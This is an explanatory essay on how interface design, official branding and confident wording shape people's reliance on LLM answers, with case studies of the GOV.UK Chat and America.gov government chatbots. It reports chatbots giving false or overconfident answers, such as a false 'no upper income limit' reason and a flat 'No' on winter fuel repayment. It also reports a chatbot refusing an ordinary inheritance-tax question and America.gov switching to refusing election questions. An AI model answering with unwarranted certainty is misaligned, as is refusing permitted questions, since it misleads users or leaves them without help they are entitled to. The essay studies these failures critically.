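# How Interface Design Conveys Certainty and Official Approval of AI Outputs

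## How presentation affects reliance, and how reliance is measured

Interface design is the arrangement of the wording, layout and order of steps that people encounter when they use a computer system. When the system produces its own answers, scores or drafts, users also judge how far to believe them partly from the interface. This matters a lot with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that produce the answers in modern chatbots. An LLM can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Because readers can tell little from the wording about whether an answer is true, they rely on what surrounds it.

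If the real time limit for an appeal is 21 days, the sentence "You have 28 days to appeal" is just as wrong on a government web page, under a crest and with two numbered citations, as it is in a plain, unsigned document headed "draft". The crest and the citations are authority cues, which are features of presentation that suggest someone has checked or approved an output.

Still, readers have some reason to heed these cues. When officials wrote and reviewed every line on an official page, a crest was decent evidence that they had done so. It is no evidence of review when a machine generates a line that nobody at the agency has read. Citations can help readers who follow them and discover the 21 days, but otherwise they only make the text look sourced.

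Evidence that presentation affects trust and reliance predates LLMs. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed studies of websites and found that trust often depended on features with no obvious link to what a system could do. In one survey of more than 1,400 people, a site's credibility depended heavily on its "real world feel", which included a quick response, a postal address and photographs of the organisation. Research articles seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of the author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. For LLMs, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) names citations, structured answers and a confident tone as signals that reinforce perceived authority, but it is a position paper and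 reports no new experiment.

An organisation that wants people to catch a machine's errors can warn them that the machine may be wrong, or change what they must do before an output takes effect. To find out which of these affects behaviour, we need separate terms for what people feel and what they do.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape acts, though no step guarantees the next. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust a suggested answer but accept it because the queue is long. Observing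 what people do is therefore a better way to measure reliance than a questionnaire about trust.

Overreliance is accepting an output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting an output when it is right. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, the Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu define appropriate reliance as accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. This requires telling the two apart, so someone who avoids overreliance by rejecting every output is not relying appropriately.

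Much of this vocabulary comes from cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect, which they attributed largely to false alarms. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating tasks without regard for the effect on human performance. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

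Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, which includes overlooking events that the machine missed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for it by comparing people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed a button at each event. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never would. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at six more.

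Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors and uses "commission error" for following a wrong instruction. The aided students made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one of them made none. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

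The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, but they still followed its errors. Low trust by itself did not protect them. These participants were students working for course credit, but Lee and See cite related monitoring experiments in which people handling several tasks overlooked failures of reliable automation, and highly experienced pilots did the same.

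### From doubt to a changed decision

Several steps separate reading a wrong answer from avoiding its consequences. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) distinguishes them for systems that people reasonably take to be speaking for an organisation, such as a service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. The user first doubts the answer, or at least recognises that it may need checking, and then tries to check it against another source. The check may or may not expose the error, and the result may or may not change what the user does.

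The appeal deadline shows how each step can fail. One reader never questions the 28-day figure. Another questions it but has no time to check. A third opens the cited page, reads the rules for a different type of appeal, and is reassured. A fourth finds the figure of 21 days but decides that the page with the crest must be more up to date. All four miss the deadline, and an experimenter who recorded only that outcome would treat them as identical, even though they need different help. A warning might help the first reader, but it would not help the third, who has already checked.

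Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Ten examine only reliance, six also examine checking, and two also examine doubt, but none examines all three. The reviewers also say that direct studies of organisations' own AI advisors in real settings remain rare. Most of the 18 studies use related tasks such as quizzes, product searches and maze puzzles.

This gap limits what one can conclude from the review's finding about generic warnings, which state that errors are possible and appear identically beside right and wrong outputs. Blanchard and colleagues find that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they cover. This finding concerns only the final effect on reliance. When a warning leaves reliance unchanged, people may have ignored it, or they may have taken it seriously but found checking too laborious. One experiment in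 the review suggests that a warning can change people's attitudes without changing their reliance, since participants grew more sceptical of AI in general but were swayed no less by the specific false claims.

Readers may doubt an answer because it contradicts itself or clashes with something they know. They may also doubt it because of the type of content, if they have learned that such systems tend to get numbers, citations, policy provisions and medical guidance wrong. This second kind of doubt should be more useful against a fluent error, because it doesn't depend on the error looking odd. A reader who knew to check every legal deadline would catch the 28 days. But none of the 18 studies varied the type of content within one design, so whether people behave this way is an open question.

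Asking users about their experience afterwards is not enough to measure reliance. In one of the reviewed experiments, people who searched with an LLM reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues prefer to look at behaviour, such as whether users opened a source, revised an answer, or repeatedly returned to the model.

### Counting both kinds of error

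Reliance is hard to measure well. The simplest method is to count how often users' final answers agree with the machine's, but this also counts people who would have given that answer unaided. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer first, show the advice, and ask again. The switch fraction is the share of people who change their answer to match the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the machine's figure divided by the distance between that figure and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees a suggestion of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

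Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most of these measures assume a single piece of advice that is plainly right or wrong. But a chatbot's answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and a user may adopt its framing while rejecting its recommendation. Their proposals include measuring how much of the machine's text users keep in the final version and planting known errors to see which users catch them.

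Measures of reliance can also mislead when right and wrong are perfectly clear, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. Without a warning, a user accepts 72 of the right suggestions and 14 of the wrong ones. With a warning, the user accepts 60 right ones and 11 wrong ones. Assume also that a user who rejects a wrong suggestion finds the right answer, and that a user who rejects a right one makes an error. This is always true for yes-or-no questions but is a simplification for open questions.

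| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, of 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Overreliance (wrong suggestions accepted) | 70% | 55% |
| Underreliance (right suggestions rejected) | 10% | 25% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 69 |

The warning reduces correct decisions from 78 to 69, even though overreliance improves from 70% to 55%. The user rejects three more wrong suggestions but also twelve more correct ones. With or without the warning, the user would have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have produced 80 correct decisions.

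Acceptance dropped by 15 percentage points for both right and wrong suggestions, from 90% to 75% for right ones and from 70% to 55% for wrong ones. The user became warier but no better at telling good advice from bad. Lee and See call this skill "resolution", the precision with which a person's trust separates more capable automation from less capable automation. A notice that reads the same beside every output can't improve resolution, because it doesn't help the user tell which outputs are more reliable.

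Whether the warning appears to have worked depends on the measure. A researcher who reports only overreliance will say that it worked. Some researchers add the rate of accepting right advice to the rate of rejecting wrong advice, and they would report no change, because the sum is 120 points in both columns (90 plus 30, then 75 plus 45). A researcher who counts correct decisions will say that the warning did harm.

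Still, wariness is not always a mistake. If half the suggestions were wrong, the same 15-point drop would leave the number of correct decisions unchanged, and if more than half were wrong, it would increase that number. The stakes also matter. Rejecting twelve more good suggestions to avoid accepting three bad ones is worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion does more than four times the harm of rejecting a good one. That is plausible when the error could be a wrongful arrest, but not when it is a bad restaurant recommendation.

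Researchers also disagree about whether to grade reliance by results. Passi and colleagues describe an alternative, from Fok and Weld, that grades the user's strategy instead. If a person is right 60% of the time at some task and a machine is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to follow the machine when unsure, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This seems the fairer way to judge a person, but it is less useful to an organisation that has to answer for the wrong decision.

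### Removing, guarding and warning

Safety engineers faced a similar choice with chemicals and machinery long before chatbots existed, and they settled on an order of preference. The first choice is to remove the hazard, and the second is to put a guard between it and people. Warnings are for cases where neither will do or some danger remains. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US workplace-safety institute's version of this order, ranks five levels of control by general effectiveness: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and, last, protective equipment.

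The order carries over to machine outputs fairly well. Removing the hazard means reducing the number of wrong outputs that reach the user, for example by tying the system's answers to verified documents or having staff review them first. A guard corresponds to a structural control, which changes the steps required before anyone can use an output, such as by requiring them to consult a second source. Cognitive forcing is a structural control that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. A notice on the screen is a warning and ranks last in the order.

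But the analogy is imperfect, because a saw guard works even when the user isn't paying attention, whereas people can complete a required check without thinking about it. Structural controls on judgement are therefore less reliable than physical guards, and the idea that they work better than warnings is a hypothesis to test case by case.

Warnings rank low because so much has to go right before one has any effect. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) summarises the process using the Communication-Human Information Processing model, which Wogalter and other colleagues developed in the 1990s. In this model, a message travels from a source through a channel, such as a label or a screen. The person who receives it must then notice it, understand it, fit it with existing attitudes and beliefs, and feel motivated to comply before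 their behaviour changes. Mayhorn and Wogalter note in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010) that processing continues through the stages only if nothing blocks it. If four in five of the readers who reached each of these four stages got through it, about 41% of all readers would do what the warning asked.

Wogalter and colleagues also give rules for designing effective warnings. A warning should stand out from its surroundings and appear close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to a filing cabinet they had to use. A warning should also include a signal word such as "danger", the specific hazard, its consequences and instructions for avoiding them.

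"AI can make mistakes" does badly by those rules because it names the hazard in the most general terms and gives neither a consequence nor an instruction. Better wording would fix part of this, but the larger problem is where to put the warning. A manufacturer knows which cabinets tip over and can label those. An agency doesn't know which of its chatbot's sentences are false, or it would correct them, so it warns about all of them. If four in five answers are right, the warning is a false alarm four times in five. Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for people's neglect of automated warnings.

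Disclaimers can also be hard to believe, because the organisation that posts them usually promotes the system as well. Blanchard and colleagues observe that marketing an AI tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to raise. On the page about the appeal deadline, a disclaimer in small print would have to counter the official approval implied by the crest.

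In the older literature, Wogalter and colleagues report that people notice, remember and obey a warning more when they have to handle it physically to use the product. A label stuck across a bottle's cap would be an example, and it acts partly as a guard as well as a warning. The closest equivalent on a screen is a box that the user must fill in before the text can go any further, for example with the deadline given on the cited page. If the box only needed a tick, the user could pass on the 28-day figure without checking it.

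## Government chatbots under an official name: GOV.UK Chat and America.gov

GOV.UK is the British government's main website, with more than 11 million visitors a week. In 2023 the agency that runs it, the Government Digital Service, began building a chatbot to answer questions from the site's pages. It launched the chatbot as GOV.UK Chat in the government's phone app in May 2026. During development, the designers published posts about how users interpreted the crown logo, the warnings and the source links. The posts show that the agency tried to lower people's confidence in a chatbot that carried the GOV.UK name. The US government, by contrast, promoted the official status of America.gov, a similar service it launched on 29 September 2026.

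GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, as the Government Digital Service explains in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The software searches GOV.UK for passages related to the question, and an LLM writes an answer from them. A check screens the answer before the user sees it. This is an attempt to remove the hazard, which safety engineers rank above guarding against it or warning about it. The LLM is less likely to invent facts, but it can still draw on the wrong page or leave out a condition that decides someone's case.

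### Users who trusted the brand

The agency had a first prototype in July 2023. Colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave during three internal phases, and a dozen users tested it. The agency then invited 1,000 people to try the chatbot. The Government Digital Service reported the results in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). In a follow-up survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% of users found the chatbot's answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who assessed a sample of answers found that they fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK and that a few were hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

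Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. The agency doesn't say how many. The mention of a duty of care suggests that these users were considering the publisher as well as the look of the page, and expected a government not to offer the public a tool that might mislead them. That expectation is sound for ordinary GOV.UK pages, which officials write and check.

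Further research, which the Government Digital Service describes in *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), found three mistaken beliefs among users:

- An answer would be wrong only if the user had made a mistake in asking the question.
- An answer could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- If an answer was wrong, the user would be able to spot it.

Each belief gives people a reason to ignore a notice that AI can make mistakes. Users who blame their own phrasing will reword the question and ask again, and if the chatbot repeats its error, the second answer will seem to confirm the first. Users who expect to notice errors will open a source only when an answer looks odd, so they won't check a wrong answer that reads fluently.

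The belief that the chatbot's answers are reliable because the information comes from GOV.UK is probably the hardest to correct, since the information does come from there. Errors arise when the LLM selects and rewrites it. The agency blurred the difference between the source and the answer when it announced a larger pilot in November 2024. It wrote that because the chatbot draws on GOV.UK, "users can trust the answer comes from government", although an LLM had written the answer and no official had read it.

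### A different look under the same name

GOV.UK's typeface, colours and crown logo are meant to assure people that they have reached the official source, but GOV.UK Chat did not yet warrant the same assurance. Its designers therefore tested a range of designs over several months. Some were deliberately provocative, with different logos or ways of displaying questions and answers, so that the team could learn which elements mattered to people. The crown logo made users see the tool as trustworthy. Boxes around the text made it feel more like a chat and drew attention to the answers, and users said that yellow made it friendlier.

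The pilot version of GOV.UK Chat looked different from the rest of GOV.UK. It had an avatar, animated elements, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". The designers wanted these features to show that the product was informal and that the agency was still learning about it. They rejected pictures of robots and magic, which can obscure how the technology works, and explored a friendly face with a clear explanation beside it.

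The crown result is direct evidence that an official emblem acts as an authority cue on a chatbot, though the post gives no numbers for it. There is less evidence that the new look countered the cue, because the agency doesn't report whether people who saw the avatar and the label doubted answers more, or checked them more often, than people who saw the crown. Some of the changes may have worked against each other, since an emoji makes a service seem less official but a friendly face can also make people more comfortable with it. The name stayed the same, so even users who noticed the unusual colours still knew they were asking GOV.UK.

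### Where to put the warning

The designers first put brief text about inaccuracy on the start page, then tried a separate page headed "before you start". Neither was effective enough in testing, so they moved the warning into the conversation. When people first opened the chatbot, they saw a series of messages, timed so that they could read each one before the next arrived. The messages explained hallucination and the use of training data, and warned that the chatbot could present wrong information confidently. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

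The messages were an improvement by the older rules for warnings, because they appeared where people were already looking, described the hazard, and required a response before users could continue. But users clicked "I understand" only once, before asking their first question. Like the tick box beside the appeal deadline, the click didn't require them to check any answer.

The agency also described hallucination as an inherent limitation of all generative AI, so that users wouldn't think of it as a fault specific to GOV.UK Chat. This description is accurate and may correct the belief that GOV.UK is an exception. The drawback is that users don't learn what to check, as they would have from a warning that this chatbot sometimes omits income limits.

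After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat can contain inaccurate information. The Government Digital Service says this is a lot higher than in previous testing, but that it asked the earlier participants about their understanding slightly differently, so some of the rise may come from the change in the question. The post doesn't give the earlier figure or the number of participants.

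Even at face value, the figure measures whether participants understood that the chatbot makes mistakes, not whether they checked its answers. That understanding belongs to doubt, the first stage in the sequence Blanchard and colleagues describe. It concerns the tool in general, so a participant could have it and still act on a particular answer. More than one in five participants lacked even this understanding, although the designers had rebuilt the introduction several times to provide it.

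In a comment on the post, Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, a local authority in north-west England, objected that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product wasn't good enough. He asked why anyone would use a tool that could undermine credibility built up over years, and suggested waiting until the technology no longer hallucinated. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that public testing would help the team find the remaining weaknesses. The agency held that nobody in the industry had reached 100% accuracy, so waiting for it would have meant having no chatbot.

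### The links under each answer

Developers first used the source links to see which pages the system had selected as relevant. Users also valued the links and followed them when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and the designers concluded that the pages had become "a marker of credibility and trustworthiness". The team developed the list into a feature called "check this answer", which links to the pages behind each answer so that people can compare the answer with its sources before acting.

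The links can therefore expose a mistake or just make the answer look sourced. Researchers have tested the second effect experimentally in AI search. The heading "check this answer" is at least an instruction. By October 2025, the agency's terms and conditions, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), referred to the links by a different heading, "GOV.UK pages used in this answer". This heading describes where the answer came from, and the instruction to check it is in a separate reminder.

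Unlike the introductory messages, the links come with every answer, when the user needs them. But users can read the answer without opening them. Under the definitions used here, the links therefore make checking easier but are not a structural control.

### From the pilots to the app

The agency ran two public pilots before the launch, the first linked from selected business pages of the website and the second in the phone app. The figures below come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), except for the final row, which comes from its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

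| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unpublicised release in the app, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | more than 7,800 | more than 15,000 |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and they rate one accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The agency says failing answers often address some parts of a question and miss others, so the remaining 10% are not necessarily entirely false. If the chatbot maintained 90% accuracy during its first seven weeks in the app, as the agency reports, up to 1,500 of the 15,000 questions may have received an answer that fell short of those standards.

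A strict standard for assessors helps, but it doesn't make an incomplete answer safe. Someone who learns about a benefit but not its income limit may be worse off than someone who got no answer. The average also doesn't show differences between topics, and users can't tell whether their question is on an easy topic.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The figures were similar in 2023, when the chatbot's answers fell short of GOV.UK's standard. The comparison is loose because the users differed and the agency lists only 45 survey responses for the app study. But in a separate test, satisfaction increased when the team simulated faster answers.

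The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how the chatbot's presentation also changed for the app. The designers removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages to save space on small screens, and used colour and contrast to separate its messages from the user's. They condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its possible inaccuracy into one. New users now go through three screens, which explain the chatbot's purpose and scope, warn that it can make mistakes and encourage users to check the sources, and explain how conversation data is used.

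In 2024 the designers wanted people to see that the chatbot was different from GOV.UK. By 2026 they wanted it to be "distinct but not different", so that people would recognise it as part of the GOV.UK brand. They were still wary of overselling it, because users had told them it felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. The designers say the shorter introduction was as clear as the longer one, but they give no new figure for how many people understood it. The figure of just under 80% comes from the earlier web version, which had a longer sequence of messages and looked more unusual.

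### Who does the checking

The British government publishes standard records of the algorithms that public bodies use, and each record has a field for human review. In the GOV.UK Chat record, published in October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote in that field that users can see which pages informed an answer and are encouraged to check them. This leaves the person who asked the question to review the answer. The terms and conditions make this explicit: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers."

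The agency's report on the pilots doesn't give the share of answers after which people opened a source link, and neither do its posts on the design and launch. The team might have been able to get this figure from its research, in which it analysed the paths of 4,764 user journeys, ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, and asked 15 people to keep diaries. The report says users appreciated being able to double-check answers easily, which describes their attitude rather than how often they checked. A count of clicks could overstate checking, because people also follow the links to use a service or read more. A better test would plant known errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose, and record how many users found them.

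Many people probably don't check the chatbot's answers. Its main attraction is that they can avoid reading GOV.UK's pages, and checking an answer means reading them. According to DSIT, research from the earlier pilot found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone and comparable to its search function. If the chatbot is only about as quick as searching, a user who also reads the sources may save no time.

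The government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), also encouraged trust in the chatbot. It promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and said people would no longer need to call helplines or go through thousands of pages, but it didn't mention that answers may be wrong. People who downloaded the app after reading the release would have already expected reliable answers when they saw the warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe this conflict between marketing and disclaimers.

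Checking the chatbot's answers is even harder for some users with disabilities, although they have the same responsibility to do it as everyone else. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* cites the app's accessibility statement of March 2026, which lists a fault that stops Android users who navigate with an external keyboard from selecting individual links within the chatbot's responses.

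### Information or advice

The chatbot drew criticism as soon as it launched. Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who founded the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked it a series of questions for *The Times* and called many of its answers misleading. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports two of them. In one, Neidle asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot answered that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". The scheme has a well-known limit of £100,000.

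Parents lose the support when their adjusted net income goes over £100,000, so someone who earned exactly that much could still be eligible. The chatbot's conclusion may therefore have been right, but the reason it gave was false. The false reason is more dangerous than the conclusion because a parent who believed it would see no risk of losing the support after a pay rise.

Neidle also asked whether he would have to declare and pay tax on the sale of two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot replied that it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this "stupid", because a MacBook isn't subject to that tax. The answer gave a general principle and left him to work out whether it applied to his sale.

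Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, replied that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was "much more accurate than the human context". LBC's report gives no figures for the human comparison. DSIT disputed Neidle's account, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). More broadly, the government says GOV.UK Chat provides general information, not personal advice. Neidle objected that it "gives the impression it provides advice".

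The distinction affects how the software works. The Government Digital Service explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that one component sorts incoming questions and treats requests for advice separately. Another LLM screens finished answers for advice. A writer for Which?, a British consumer organisation, ran into these filters when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot refused twice and, on the third attempt, replied that its response had not met the content guidelines, and rewording the question didn't help.

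The chatbot does answer other personal questions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that publishes tax guidance, tested it in May 2026 for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Writing as a pensioner on £33,000 a year, the testers asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But repayment depends on whether a person's total taxable income exceeds £35,000, and the question had mentioned only a pension. Further down, the answer did include advice to check total income against the threshold, with a link to the right guidance. The testers worried that many people would stop reading after the first line.

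A pensioner is unlikely to read that first line as general information. It answers a question about one person's money, addresses that person as "you" and gives a verdict. DSIT's own record describes the product as offering "quick, personalised answers". The department may have a workable definition of advice for its filters, but users can't tell from the form of the answer where general information ends and advice begins. An opening such as "It depends on your total income" would have made the missing fact obvious without a separate warning.

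The same testers found that the chatbot correctly answered whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. A gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. The testers judged the chatbot's accuracy on tax to be below 90%, though they acknowledged that their sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only one subject.

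Someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. According to the consumer group Which?, wrong advice may bind the tax authority, HMRC, only if it was reasonable to rely on the advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. Because the app repeatedly tells people to double-check, Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to overturn a fine. Its view is not a legal ruling, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot. If Which? is right, the app's warnings can make users pay for an error even when the warnings don't help anyone avoid it.

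### America.gov

Unlike GOV.UK Chat, the American service emphasises its own authority. Its homepage greets visitors with "Hello, America", and its chatbot calls itself "America", as Cameron reports in *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*. The site describes itself as using AI "to get simple answers only from official government sources", as quoted in Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, went further at the launch, telling the audience that the developers had trained the system on "one official source of truth", the United States government, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Launch details summarised in Business Today's *Trump’s America.gov goes live* promised immediate, verified answers.

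These statements conflate where information comes from with whether anyone has checked the answer. The chatbot draws on roughly 29,000 government websites and writes each answer on demand, so officials can't have read it beforehand. The site tells visitors they can review the sources themselves, but the name, the first-person voice and the promise of a single truth encourage people to treat an answer as an official government statement.

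On its first day, the America.gov chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's claims, including his claim that he won the 2020 election. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot with the comment, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." The joke works only because the chatbot carries the government's name. The chatbot also answered that Americans pay tariffs, while the White House maintained in a statement that foreigners would ultimately bear the cost, which left the public with two official positions.

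The chatbot's answers about the election then changed. On 29 September, it answered a question about whether there had been widespread fraud in 2020 by saying that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". On 30 September, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report, includes both answers and states that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The change may have begun earlier, since Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* describes refusals of "political questions" during the launch. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on inflation.

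Whatever the cause, the federal assessments of the election had not changed overnight. Official guidance pages can carry a dated list of updates, as GOV.UK's do, so readers can see when the wording changed. The public has no such record of a generated answer unless somebody saves it. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises users of GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots, and the first day's answers about the election became widely known because people had taken screenshots of them.

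Government pages can also contradict each other, which leaves a chatbot without a single official answer to give. A CBS News reporter put 37 health questions to America.gov's chatbot for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, including whether vaccines cause autism. In November 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had ordered a change to a page on that topic from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The page now denies that "vaccines do not cause autism" is an evidence-based claim, while other CDC pages still report that studies find no link. The chatbot pointed out the contradiction, quoted both versions and cited state health officials who consider the new wording inconsistent with the research. It added that it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine.

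That answer openly described the state of the official pages. It was less useful to a parent who wanted to know what the research had found, because a chatbot that relies on official sources has trouble when officials depart from the evidence.

The chatbot did worse on hepatitis B. In December 2025 the CDC dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive the vaccine. In March 2026 a federal judge paused that change, which restored the recommendation, and the government appealed. The reporter asked about the newborn dose in three ways, and each time the chatbot followed the December page without mentioning the court order. When the reporter asked how it chooses between conflicting pages, it replied that it gives priority to the agency that runs the programme and, after that, to the most recent official source. This rule is sensible, but it fails when a court has suspended the policy on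 the newest page.

A source link would not have exposed this mistake, because a parent who opened the CDC's December page to check the chatbot's answer would have found that it matched. In the winter fuel payment case, a pensioner who read the linked guidance could have discovered that total income mattered.

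## How an AI system words its confidence

GOV.UK Chat began its answer about the winter fuel payment with a flat "No", where a human adviser would probably have said, "I don't think so, but it depends on your other income." Listeners use hedges like "I don't think so" to judge how far to rely on a statement. LLMs can hedge too, but in the studies so far they seldom did so unprompted, and their hedges were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

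### Why the answers sound certain

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA and Claude. When they asked only the question, just 5% of answers contained a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When they also asked for a level of certainty, about 65% did. Most of the models used emphatic phrases such as "I'm confident" more often than hedges, and 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

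An answer can sound certain without an emphatic phrase. In a second experiment, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened emphatically, and about as often when it opened with plain words such as "The answer is". When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers apparently take the absence of a hedge as confidence, so an LLM's default style conveys certainty even if no designer intended it.

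Training is part of the cause. Developers commonly refine LLMs by having people compare possible answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Zhou and colleagues identify this stage as a key source of overconfident wording, because the people comparing answers are biased against expressions of uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest another possible cause, which they didn't test. An LLM writes one word after another, so the most likely text to follow an answer may be a passage that supports it.

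Developers also tend to optimise their systems to respond every time, as Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, citing Kalai and others. A test encourages this if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. With four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

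Newer models make fewer confident errors. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that 11% of emphatic English answers from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, were wrong. The comparison with the other study's 47% is rough because the two studies prompted the models differently, although they drew questions from the same benchmark. Much of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4o's higher overall accuracy, since its emphatic answers were only slightly more accurate than its hedged ones.

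There is less evidence for 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models often default to confident, fluent answers and can't reliably express uncertainty, but they cite studies from 2023 and 2024. All the measurements of wording described here used models released by July 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer systems.

### What the model computes and what readers infer

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of those days. An LLM's accuracy can be compared with two kinds of confidence. The first is internal, the probability the model assigns to each possible next word as it produces text. The second is the confidence readers infer from the finished answer, since interfaces don't normally display those probabilities.

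Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while readers judge each answer 85% likely to be right. Readers overestimate the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Suppose also that the model's internal confidence is 90% for half the answers and 30% for the other half, and that both figures are accurate.

| | 50 answers with high internal confidence | 50 answers with low internal confidence | All 100 |
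|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Internal confidence | 90% | 30% | 60% on average |
| Readers' confidence | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Readers' confidence is about right for the first half of these invented answers and 55 percentage points too high for the second half. If they lowered their estimate to 60% for every answer, they would technically be perfectly calibrated, but they still wouldn't know which half to check.

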